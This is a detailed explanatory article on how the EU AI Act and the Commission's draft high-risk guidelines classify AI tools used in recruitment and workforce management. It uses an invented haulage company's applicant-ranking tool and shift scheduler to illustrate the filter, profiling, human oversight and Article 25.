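# Assessing AI used on workers: decision support, human challenge and the power to stop a system

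## The three questions and the legal terms they depend on

Employers use artificial intelligence to advertise jobs, sort applications, plan shifts and judge performance. The European Union's main law on such systems is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, also applies.

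In an invented but ordinary case, a haulage company has ten vacancies for depot supervisors and 400 applications. It has bought a tool that reads each CV, compares it with the job description and records of earlier hires, and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the list sorted by score, reads from the top and invites thirty people to interview. Three questions about this arrangement matter.

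Does the score support the recruiter's decision, or in effect make it? The company would probably say that the recruiter decides, and that may well be true for the thirty people she invited. But if nobody opened the file of the applicant ranked 212th, the score is the only assessment he received.

Can a competent person challenge the score and correct it? The *reviewer*, here the recruiter, is the person who receives an AI output and may accept, change or reject it. She needs some idea of what the score is based on, enough time to examine that basis, and permission to depart from the score. An *override* is a departure from the output in one case.

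Can someone stop the tool? Suppose the company learns in the third week that the tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment. An override corrects one applicant's result but leaves the other 399 unchanged. *Stopping* the tool means halting all scoring, and somebody needs the authority, the technical access and another way of getting through the applications to do that.

How much the score influences the decision can help to settle whether the AI Act's strict rules apply. Ensuring that people can challenge a score and stop the tool is chiefly a duty that follows once those rules apply.

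### Who owes the duties

The Act divides most duties between two roles, defined in Article 3 and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the example, the software vendor is the provider and the haulage company is the deployer. A vendor in the United States would have the same duties, because the Act also applies to companies outside the EU when their system's output is for use inside the EU.

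The Act places heavier duties on providers than on deployers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's explainer, lists what the provider of a high-risk system must do before release: assess and reduce the risks of that particular product, write detailed technical documentation, assess and declare conformity with the Act, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Much of this is hard to reconstruct after the software is finished. A deployer's duties concern how it uses the system, and include telling people that AI plays a part in decisions about them and assigning competent people to oversee it.

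An employer can be a provider without selling anything. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a company that builds its own scoring tool is a provider. Under Article 25(1), an organisation also takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report gives the examples of using a general-purpose generative AI tool for a high-risk purpose and creating an AI agent to sift CVs or manage performance.

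Whether that happens depends heavily on the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, its promotional or sales material and statements, and its technical documentation. A vendor therefore cannot advertise a product as a way to find the best candidates and then describe it in the manual as a document viewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go much further. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote that use.

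This reading is open to argument. The definition in Article 3 refers to the use the provider specifies, but the draft extends it to uses the provider fails to rule out. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose, and the European Commission itself insists on keeping the two apart. Under the draft's reading, if a recruiter pastes 400 CVs into an office chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot's maker may already be the provider of a high-risk system because it never excluded such use. If the maker did exclude it, clearly and in all its materials, the employer may have become the provider by changing the purpose.

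### The employment use cases and the order of the test

A *high-risk system* is an AI system that Article 6 of the Act subjects to the strict requirements just described. Some AI systems qualify because they are used in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, but this category has little to do with hiring or managing people. For employers, the relevant provision is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. Point 4 covers employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment, and its entries are the *employment use cases*.

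Point 4(a) covers systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The words "in particular" make these uses examples, so the point can also cover other recruitment tools.

Point 4(b) concerns people who already have a working relationship. It covers systems intended for any of the following:

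- making decisions that affect the terms of the relationship;
- making decisions on promotion, or on ending the contract;
- allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics";
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

The entry on tasks covers only some ways of allocating work. Software that sends the next delivery to the nearest free van allocates work based on the van's position and not, at least on its face, on anything about the driver. The phrase "work-related relationships", however, is wider than "employment contracts" and, together with the reference to self-employment, appears to cover contractors as well as staff.

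To find out whether a given tool is high-risk, one works through Article 6 in order:

1. **Is it an AI system?** The Act's definition requires a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission points out that some software, and some automated decision-making, falls outside it. A script that rejects every applicant without a driving licence, because a programmer wrote exactly that rule, probably does.
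2. **Does Annex III list its intended purpose?** If the purpose matches no entry, the system is not high-risk by this route.
3. **Does the filter apply?** The *filter* is the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that have a listed purpose but do only limited tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, and pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption includes systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. *Material influence* means an effect on the substance of the decision, and so on its outcome.
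4. **Does it profile?** *Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance or reliability. The AI Act borrows the term from the GDPR. A system with a listed purpose that profiles people is always high-risk, and the filter cannot rescue it.

The haulage company's tool learns from earlier hires, its purpose is to evaluate candidates, and its score evaluates a person using that person's data. It is high-risk on any ordinary reading, and the last step would make it so even if the vendor had a respectable argument at the third. The same will hold for many tools in this field, since employers mostly buy them to judge individuals. Whether an output supports or makes a decision can change the classification only for a system that has a listed purpose and does not profile anyone.

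The provider makes this assessment before release. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A provider also cannot avoid this classification by dividing a product into parts. If one component extracts facts from CVs, another scores them and a third draws up the shortlist, the draft treats all three as a single system when their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

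A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasons and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the information a registration must contain but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. Some check of this kind is necessary because the company that judges whether the strict rules apply also saves money if they do not.

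### Why a human reviewer does not lower the class

Mondaq reports that, under the Commission's draft, having a person sign off each result does not lower a system's risk classification, though many employers will assume it does. Classification depends on the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system, and a reviewer's involvement changes neither. Human oversight is a requirement for systems that are already high-risk.

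This is consistent with a filter that depends on material influence if we judge influence by the task the provider designed the system to do. Software that converts 400 CVs into one layout doesn't give the recruiter an assessment of the applicants that she could follow or reject. The haulage company's tool does assess each applicant for her, and that remains its task however carefully she reads the files afterwards.

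The powers to challenge and to stop a system matter at the next stage, after classification. Among other things, Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them override an output and stop the system. If the haulage company can do neither, its tool stays in the same class, but the company and its vendor have a compliance problem. Adding a well-designed stop button would not take a scoring tool out of the high-risk class either.

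The possibility of human override affects classification only indirectly, through Article 7. That article allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III, and the criteria it must consider include how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Another criterion is any imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, which usually exists between an employer and a job applicant. These criteria help the Commission decide which uses belong on the list, but a provider cannot invoke them to take its own product off it.

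The reviewer has a different role in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts *solely automated decisions* that have a legal or similarly significant effect, and meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside that restriction.

### Two senses of "risk-proportionate"

People who write about AI governance often call for "risk-proportionate" rules or checks, and the phrase covers two different things.

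The AI Act makes its requirements proportionate to risk by sorting systems into fixed categories. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: unacceptable risk, which the Act prohibits; high risk; limited risk; and minimal or no risk. One of its examples of high risk is CV-sorting software for recruitment. The category depends on how the system is used, regardless of how large or careful the employer is, so a firm that hires three people a year with a scoring tool uses a high-risk system just as a supermarket chain does. Companies have some flexibility in how they meet their duties within the category, but this doesn't change the classification. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and a small provider may run a simpler quality management system than a large one.

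The other sense concerns how deeply an organisation chooses to examine each use, which no annex prescribes. The haulage company might spend an hour on a tool that finds free interview slots and several weeks on the one that scores applicants. It might test the scoring tool again before using it to choose people for redundancy, where an error costs someone a job they already have. The choice depends on how many people the use affects, how badly a mistake would hurt them and how easily anyone could correct it.

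A system may pass the filter and still need close scrutiny, for example because recruiters have begun to rely on it in ways its provider never described. Conversely, a high-risk scoring tool remains high-risk, with all the obligations that follow, even if the company using it considers it harmless. Article 2(11) also allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do so.

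### The dates and the standing of the guidelines

The high-risk rules for employment systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In the Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for these and all other Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

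The main reasons the legislators gave were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act, so missing standards leave providers unsure how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

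Article 111(2) is more lenient towards high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that if a provider lawfully placed even one unit of a system on the market before that date, it may market further units of the same type and model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. After December 2027, some employers may therefore still be using scoring tools that have never gone through the Act's conformity assessment.

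Parts of the Act already bind employers. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The GDPR applies throughout.

The classification guidelines are late too. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft on 19 May. According to the law firm Arendt, the consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It appears not to have done so by early December, and the text may still change.

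Even the final guidelines will not bind courts. The European Commission states in the draft that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities supervising the market are still expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Secure Privacy advises any provider that classifies its system differently from the guidelines to keep its reasons on file.

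## An applicant-ranking tool under the AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines give an example very similar to the haulage company's tool and classify it as high-risk. The software compares CVs and other information about candidates, including their "cognitive, social and emotional competencies", with job descriptions or records of earlier hiring. It produces scores, rankings (a "top 5", for instance) or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters draw up shortlists from the results and may review, override or add to them.

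### Classifying the tool step by step

The tool is an AI system because it infers a score from CVs and hiring data. Its purpose is listed in point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers the evaluation of candidates. In its draft, the European Commission reads "evaluate" broadly. Any assessment of someone's suitability, merit or potential counts if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by moving some applicants up the list, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. Under the draft, software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies falls outside point 4(a) as long as the results go only to the jobseeker, although the matching technique may be much the same. Matching software is high-risk when an employment agency's caseworkers use it to refer people to employers.

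The filter doesn't take the tool out of the high-risk category. A score is a value judgement, so producing one is more than a narrow procedural task. No human has finished an assessment that the tool could improve or check. Judging a particular applicant also goes beyond preparatory work for someone else's judgement.

The tool also profiles applicants, which would make it high-risk even if the score were only a minor input to the decision. The draft doesn't mention profiling in the example and relies instead on scores and rankings being a "primary input".

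If the vendor redesigns the tool so that the recruiter sees the scores only after writing her own shortlist, she may well judge more independently. But the tool still evaluates and profiles every applicant, so it remains high-risk.

### When human involvement counts

Letting a recruiter override the score does not change the tool's purpose or, therefore, its class. The European Commission gives human involvement a small role at the filter stage, where it can be evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a human has already finished. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

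So it matters whether the human work limits the system's task or only follows it. If recruiters write the selection criteria and the software only lays them out in an advertisement, the recruiters have left it little of substance to do. But when the software scores the applicants, the fact that recruiters check the scores doesn't show that its contribution is small.

Some of the draft's other examples fit this scheme less well because they consider how people use a system, whereas the provider has to classify it before anyone uses it. In the example of background checks that give applicants a risk score, the European Commission observes that human review is formally part of the process, but that in practice the output heavily influences who advances. In the employment agency example, it notes that caseworkers may rely heavily on the system to cope with large volumes.

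The two can be reconciled, since the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use. A vendor that sells to high-volume recruiters can guess that nobody will read every file. But vendors would then have to predict their customers' habits, and one that designed its product for careful reviewers could fairly object to being held responsible for other people's shortcuts. That objection would make no difference if the tool profiles applicants.

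### The four conditions of the filter

A system with a listed purpose passes the filter if it meets any one of four conditions and does not profile anyone. The European Commission's web page *Employment*, which presents the draft's examples for this area, includes at least one exempted system for each condition.

The condition in Article 6(3)(a) is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. The example is interview-scheduling software, which compares calendars, proposes times that respect time zones and a daily limit on meetings, sends reminders and arranges support such as sign language interpretation on request. None of this contributes to choosing a candidate. Converting file formats, finding duplicates and sorting documents into fixed categories are also procedural. Under this condition, the haulage company could therefore have software sort applications by depot, but not into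 "useful" and "less useful". If the scheduler began to offer the strongest candidates the earliest interviews, it would have to assess who was strongest and would no longer qualify for the exemption.

Under point (b), a system may improve the result of a completed human activity. In the European Commission's example, managers at a consultancy finish their promotion reports, including the ratings, recommendations and reasons. An AI writing assistant then tidies the language, applies the house style and flags wording that may be biased, and company policy requires the manager to check the revised text. The draft guidelines stress that the legislators chose "improve" over "review". The system may refine the result but must not produce a materially different one, or change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. An assistant that suggested "good" in place of "excellent" would not qualify.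 One that turned a manager's rough notes into a full justification would probably not qualify either, because the manager would not have completed the activity beforehand.

Point (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. A company might audit its past hiring by running statistical models over anonymised CV scores, interview notes and outcomes to look for bias. This condition gives the software a more substantial role than the others do, because its findings may lead someone to reopen a decision. The European Commission therefore sets three limits:

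- People must have completed the original assessment.
- The system may only compare decisions after the event. It may not derive criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
- Nobody may change the original assessment because of the comparison without a proper human review, which must consider the system's finding together with the material behind the first decision.

A ranking tool that learns from earlier hires does exactly what the second limit rules out.

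Preparatory tasks, under point (d), come before the assessment. For example, a manufacturing company has a system that collects attendance entries from its timekeeping application, arranges them in monthly reports and sends these to managers on a fixed date. The system does not score or flag anyone or make recommendations, and managers evaluate employees independently. If it highlighted the ten employees who had most often been late, its task would no longer count as preparatory. Preparatory tasks differ from procedural tasks mainly in timing, since procedural tasks may also take place during the assessment. Some tasks meet both conditions.

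The draft does not always distinguish between the conditions. It exempts software that organises CVs in a searchable database as a narrow procedural task, but cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Meeting one condition is enough, so the exemption may well be right, but a provider has to name the condition it relies on, and this example gives little help with that.

The boundary between exempted systems and those outside Annex III altogether is harder to follow. By the European Commission's own account, the interview scheduler contributes nothing to the selection of candidates, yet it falls within point 4(a) and needs the filter to be exempt. Software that searches job advertisements for discriminatory wording is outside point 4(a). Both systems are used in recruitment and neither assesses applicants, but only the scheduler's provider must document and register its system.

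### Information, recommendations and material influence

All four conditions describe systems that typically have no material influence on a decision. *Recital 53*, the Act's explanatory text on the filter (copied at artificialintelligenceact.eu), links the exemption to systems that do not materially influence decisions "or do not harm those interests substantially", meaning the interests that the listed areas protect. The test of material influence is the same whether a human or a machine takes the decision. For preparatory tasks, the possible effect on the later assessment must be very low.

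Under the European Commission's draft, an output meant to inform somebody's assessment is preparatory only if it is "a general input or factor", such as supplementary information. The draft gives the example of a system that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the claim. A system that produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case plays a decisive role. In the haulage company, software that displayed the pay grades in a collective agreement would be giving general information, but it would be evaluating an applicant if it put her in one of those grades.

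Many outputs are neither. The attendance report concerns particular employees, so it isn't general in the ordinary sense, but it is exempt because it makes no judgement about them. The examples suggest that the boundary is between facts and judgements, though some cases remain difficult. A program that condenses a six-page CV into five lines recommends nobody, but it selects what the recruiter will read. Under the draft, a system isn't procedural if it labels material as more or less useful, and an example about visa files also excludes software that hides documents. A summary that leaves out half of someone's career comes close to doing both.

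Searching raises a similar problem. The European Commission treats software as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, searches social media and CV databases, and generates a shortlist. The exempted CV database also lets recruiters search by their own criteria. If it lists the best match first, the results serve much the same purpose as a shortlist, so the exemption may depend on how the software orders them.

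The draft classifies two job-description generators differently, depending on whether the recruiter or the system determines the required qualifications and skills. With the first, a recruiter enters the tasks, qualifications and skills, and the system turns them into a description. This is a narrow procedural task, so the system should be exempt. The second is high-risk because it works out the necessary qualifications and skills itself from a broad account of the position. A generator is also high-risk if it then compares CVs with the description and recommends suitable candidates.

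A generator can set the qualifications without processing data about any applicant, so the profiling rule may not apply to it. The objection is that it influences the criteria. If the haulage company types in "night-shift depot supervisor" and the software adds a logistics degree as a requirement, many experienced warehouse staff will not apply. The European Commission warns in a footnote that descriptions drafted from biased data, such as past recruitment patterns, can increase the risk of discrimination.

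A recruiter can read a one-page advertisement and delete the degree requirement, which gives her far better control than she has over 400 scores. Under the draft, this makes no difference, because her ability to edit is human involvement after the system has produced its output. That seems strict for software that many people use just to get a first version. However, the recruiter would have to notice that the degree was unnecessary, and people who never applied are unlikely to point it out.

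### When a system profiles people

Every AI system processes data automatically, so to decide whether a system profiles people, a provider only has to check whether the data are personal and whether the system evaluates someone. According to the European Commission, an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. Listing the applicants who hold a lorry licence would therefore not usually be profiling, but estimating which applicants will resign within a year would be.

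The person profiled does not have to be the applicant. In one of the draft's examples, software looks for departures from earlier recruitment decisions while recruitment is still under way, and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The software might otherwise have met the pattern-detection condition, but it cannot be exempt because it profiles the recruiters. The hiring audit described earlier avoids this problem by using anonymised data and evaluating neither recruiters nor applicants.

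A company can therefore use an exempted system to find out whether its hiring is biased, but software that assesses which recruiter is responsible is high-risk. The high-risk classification may discourage a useful inquiry, but recruiters are workers too, and they could lose their jobs over a finding of bias.

### Linked modules and agents

On its own, software that turns CVs into structured data is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, and recital 53 gives this kind of conversion as an example. Once the software supplies data to the haulage company's scoring tool, the European Commission assesses the two as a single system, and the software loses its exemption.

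A procedural or preparatory module connected to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The interview scheduler seems to pass this test when it receives a shortlist that the recruiter has already approved, because information then travels only from the ranking tool to the scheduler. If the scheduler also recorded how quickly applicants replied, and the ranking tool treated a quick reply as a sign of enthusiasm, the two would be hard to separate.

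The same approach applies to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. An agent told to fill ten vacancies might open the mailbox, extract details from the CVs, return incomplete applications, look people up online and send invitations. A vendor could describe several of these actions as clerical, but together they determine who gets an interview.

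The draft has two versions of this rule. Paragraph 75 covers linked actions as long as they jointly serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 90, a system can't use the filter if it is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and the condition about purpose isn't repeated. On a literal reading, software that only books interviews would lose its exemption if an agent operated it. That is probably not the intention, because paragraph 90 appears to refer back to paragraph 75, although it gives the wrong paragraph number. The final guidelines could easily correct this.

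### What an exempted provider still owes

The filter removes the high-risk obligations for both the provider and its customers. An employer that uses an exempted system does not have the deployer's duties to provide human oversight or tell people about the system. Other laws, including the GDPR, still apply.

The European Commission expects the provider's written assessment to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls within Annex III, which filter condition it meets and how, and why it does not profile anyone.

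In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register the system, which they call "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the entry by removing the short summary of the grounds for the exemption (Annex VIII, Section B, point 7) and the list of member states where the system was available (point 9).

The loss of point 7 matters to employers because the European Commission encourages them to look up an exempted system in the database before they buy it. The haulage company would find the intended purpose and the condition the vendor relies on, but would have to ask the vendor for the reasoning.

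Authorities have stronger powers under Article 80. They can examine a classification, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and order corrective action. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

### A manager, a chatbot and Article 25

Suppose a depot manager ignores the ranking tool, pastes twenty CVs into the general-purpose chatbot the company licenses for office work, and asks it to rank them. Putting the CVs into one format would have been a procedural task, but ranking the applicants evaluates them and involves profiling, so no one can rely on the filter. Who has the provider's duties depends largely on what the chatbot's maker has published.

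Under the draft, the maker is the provider and the haulage company only a deployer, unless the maker has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment in all its materials. If it has, Article 25(1)(c) applies. This provision transfers the provider's obligations to an organisation that modifies the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" in a way that makes it high-risk. The haulage company would then have to prepare technical documentation and declare conformity for software it did not build and can't inspect.

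The Digital Omnibus has changed this. When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. The European Parliament and Council specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also made breaches of the duty punishable by a fine. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

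A well-drafted exclusion can therefore both shift the obligations to the employer and release the chatbot's maker from helping to meet them. An employer that took on these obligations because one manager used the chatbot to save a few hours could hardly comply. Its realistic option is to forbid such use and enforce the ban.

Pasting CVs into a chatbot may not "modify" its intended purpose. Data Protection Report treats use for a high-risk purpose as enough to modify it. An employer could answer that the provider's own statements define the intended purpose, and that a user can disregard those statements without altering them. The Act's separate term for foreseeable misuse would also be largely redundant if every such use created a new provider. But if this argument is right, nobody might owe the high-risk duties for a chatbot that ranks job applicants.

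Whether the chatbot has a new purpose should depend partly on how the company uses it. One manager's experiment is a weak example of a new purpose. If head office writes a standard prompt, instructs every depot to use it and keeps the rankings on file, the company has given the chatbot a new purpose in any ordinary sense.

If the maker should have classified its chatbot as high-risk but did not, the system still, strictly speaking, "has not been classified as high-risk", and the employer might inherit the obligations because of the maker's mistake. That would be perverse, and an authority would have good reason to look to the maker first. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should explain when its three grounds apply.

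### How wide the filter is

Paragraph 88 contains the draft's most contestable statement about the filter. The European Commission regards the four conditions as exhaustive. A system that meets one of them may count as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and the provider does not separately assess whether it poses such a risk. Under the same paragraph, providers must interpret the conditions narrowly, in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the outcome.

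The wording of Article 6(3) is less clear-cut. In Springlex's copy of the provision, *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, two subparagraphs have to be read together. The first exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The second provides that the first "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled" and lists the four conditions.

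A vendor could use this wording to argue for a wider exemption. "Including" suggests that a system can be harmless in ways other than lacking influence, and recital 53 mentions systems that do not substantially harm the protected interests. The second subparagraph also does not say "only where". For example, a company that interviews every applicant might use a generator that adds one mild preference to its job advertisement. The generator has some influence on the process, but the vendor might claim an exemption solely because it can hardly hurt anybody.

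This argument is probably wrong. The European Commission points out that it can add new conditions to Article 6(3), but Article 6(6) allows this only where there is evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk. If providers could already exempt such systems on general grounds, the power would have little purpose. A recital can help explain Article 6(3), but it cannot add a fifth condition to the list.

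The contrary argument, for a narrower filter, has more support in the text. When a system meets one of the conditions, the first subparagraph applies, and that subparagraph refers to a system that poses no significant risk. On this reading, a provider has to show both that its system meets a condition and that it poses no significant risk. For example, software that converts CVs into a standard format might lose qualifications written in certain alphabets. Its task is narrow and procedural, but it could deprive a whole group of applicants of their chance of an interview. A trade union or an anti-discrimination body would have good reason to press this argument.

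One can defend paragraph 88 on practical grounds. The legislators seem to have chosen four recognisable kinds of task so that providers would not have to estimate harm in the abstract, since a provider with a stake in the result might underestimate it. The converter's fault also concerns how well it works, not what it is for, and discrimination law still applies to an employer that rejects people because of that fault. But applicants then depend on somebody noticing the missing qualifications, without the testing and documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system.

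The European Commission doesn't follow paragraph 88 consistently either. In the draft's discussion of recruitment tools, the Commission says it is "key" to examine the potential impact on candidates' opportunities, or the risk of discrimination, when deciding whether the filter applies. It exempts the simpler job-description generator partly because it "poses only limited risks". In both cases, the Commission is assessing risk. The most workable reading may be that a provider need not run a separate risk test but must consider likely harm when deciding whether a task is really narrow or preparatory. The final guidelines would be clearer if they said so.

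A vendor of CV-conversion software may find the rules unfair for a different reason, because it can lose the exemption when a customer connects its product to a scoring tool. But if the vendor designed and sold the product for independent use, it has a good argument that the customer created the high-risk combination, and Article 25 can place the provider's duties on the customer. The vendor's position is much weaker if its sales material advertises the connection.

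Employers might welcome a short list of conditions because it is easier to apply than an open-ended test of harm. Workers' representatives could object that the provider applies the list to its own product, that the public register no longer gives reasons, and that the applicant may never learn that an exempted system handled her file. The inspection powers in Article 80 are the main answer to these objections, but they will achieve little unless authorities use them. New York City's law on hiring tools raises the same doubt about letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

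## A shift scheduler under the AI Act

After hiring its supervisors, the haulage company buys software that draws up a weekly roster for the drivers and warehouse staff at each depot. The software is an AI system because it learns from past deliveries how many people each shift will need. It then fills the shifts. Since the company is using it to manage workers rather than recruit them, the relevant entry in Annex III is now point 4(b), on managing people at work.

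Small differences in such a product can change its class. The table shows how five versions would fare under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| What the software does | Class under the draft | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigns shifts using only the workers' stated availability and the permits a job requires | Outside point 4(b) | The roster doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour or personal traits |
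| Also uses punctuality and shift-acceptance rates | High-risk | Behaviour affects who gets which shift |
| Uses the same data, but a manager must confirm each roster | High-risk | Confirmation doesn't change the software's purpose |
| Only suggests busy areas, and nobody records or penalises a worker's choice to ignore the suggestion | Outside point 4(b) | Workers are free to ignore it |
| Warns a worker about a possible problem and tells nobody else | Outside point 4(b) | Only the worker receives the warning |

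### Availability and permits

The simplest scheduler matches people to shifts by when they have said they can work and whether they hold the necessary permit. Under the draft, software that allocates tasks is outside point 4(b) if it relies only on "objective, neutral, and external criteria" tied directly to the requirements of the job. The European Commission's examples of such criteria include availability that workers enter in a scheduling tool, a forklift permit and, generally, distance from a delivery address.

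Paragraph 271 describes neutral criteria as external factors that "preclude the execution of the required tasks". A useful test is therefore whether a fact makes the work impossible or only makes the worker a less attractive choice. An employee who is away on Friday cannot work a Friday shift, whereas one who was late twice last month still can, even though the employer has a reason to prefer someone else.

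The test doesn't resolve every case. The draft usually treats distance as neutral, though distance rarely makes a delivery impossible. Availability is also less neutral than it looks, because parents of small children and people who observe a weekly day of rest will offer fewer hours. The European Commission warns that neutral criteria must not be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity, and excludes attributes that EU discrimination law covers, but it does not discuss this problem with availability. A worker's availability next week is probably a neutral fact, while a record of how often she has been available over the past year is closer to a reliability score.

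### When a roster changes the terms of the job

A vendor of neutral software could overlook another part of point 4(b), which covers systems for making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship. The European Commission defines these terms as elements so fundamental that one side might not have agreed to the relationship if they were missing or different. They include pay, leave, rest periods and working-time arrangements, and a roster concerns working time.

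Paragraph 262 requires a decision to reach "a threshold of significance", so not every roster is in scope. Ordinary daily management within the agreed terms falls below the threshold. The draft's examples are allocating office space and setting lunch or break times within a shift, as long as the total break stays the same. Refusing a leave request or significantly changing somebody's regular hours is above the threshold.

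Suppose a driver's contract provides for five daytime shifts a week, on days the company chooses. Assigning him Tuesday instead of Wednesday is an operational choice. But software that moves him to nights for the winter changes his regular hours and should be high-risk, even if it uses only data on availability and permits. The filter would be unlikely to exempt it, since the software would be making the decision itself.

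The vendor could reply that paragraph 272 places neutral task allocation outside "the use case listed in point 4(b)", apparently without reservation. But that paragraph is part of the draft's discussion of task allocation. It would be odd if an employer could use software to move people to night work without the strict rules applying, just because the software used no data about their behaviour.

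The threshold is hardest to apply to people without fixed hours. A casual warehouse worker with no guaranteed shifts loses no contractual right when the software offers her one shift instead of four, but she loses most of her pay for the week. Paragraph 262 concerns material changes to rights or obligations, which suggests that a single week with few shifts falls below the threshold. However, the European Commission also counts omissions as decisions, and its concept of termination includes any act with an equivalent effect. If the software never offers her another shift, the company has in effect ended the working relationship.

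The draft applies this approach to an online tutoring platform. Its software combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score, and suspends a tutor's account for a month if the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks. If the low ratings persist, it deactivates the account permanently. The European Commission treats this as termination, although the tutors are self-employed and nobody dismisses them.

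A provider should also consider rosters together. One weekend shift is ordinary management, but forty in a year may amount to a change in someone's regular hours. The draft discusses decisions individually, although the same software produces all fifty-two weekly rosters in a year.

### Adding punctuality and acceptance rates

An update lets the software consider workers' punctuality and how often they accept the shifts it offers. The product now closely resembles the European Commission's example of a scheduler at a retail or logistics company. The scheduler in that example ranks workers for each slot by punctuality, missed shifts, acceptance rates and ratings from customers or managers. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts, while the others may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable schedules. Anyone who declines a "priority offer" drops down the ranking.

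Such software is high-risk because it allocates tasks based on behaviour. The draft lists punctuality, responsiveness to customers, reliability metrics and performance ratings as behavioural indicators. The software also evaluates behaviour, and the European Commission mentions systems that assess workers for low acceptance rates or declining tasks. Ranking people by their records is profiling, so the filter is unavailable. The draft reaches the same result for the retail scheduler, citing its effects on pay, access to priority tasks and possibly progression.

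The threshold of significance applies to decisions about the terms of work, not to task allocation. Paragraph 269 extends the entry on tasks to "any individual task allocation" based on behaviour or personal traits. The company could therefore use software that ignores both to decide who unloads which lorry, but software that gave the easiest loads to the most punctual workers would be high-risk.

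The European Commission justifies regulating how work is allocated on the grounds that the effects build up. Complex, visible or lucrative assignments can lead to advancement, while a run of repetitive ones may in practice rule out promotion. In another of its examples, a law firm's system scores associates on billed hours, turnaround times, replies to emails and participation in voluntary activities, and uses the score to distribute client matters. An associate who gets only dull cases for three years has a weaker claim to partnership, even though no single allocation did much harm.

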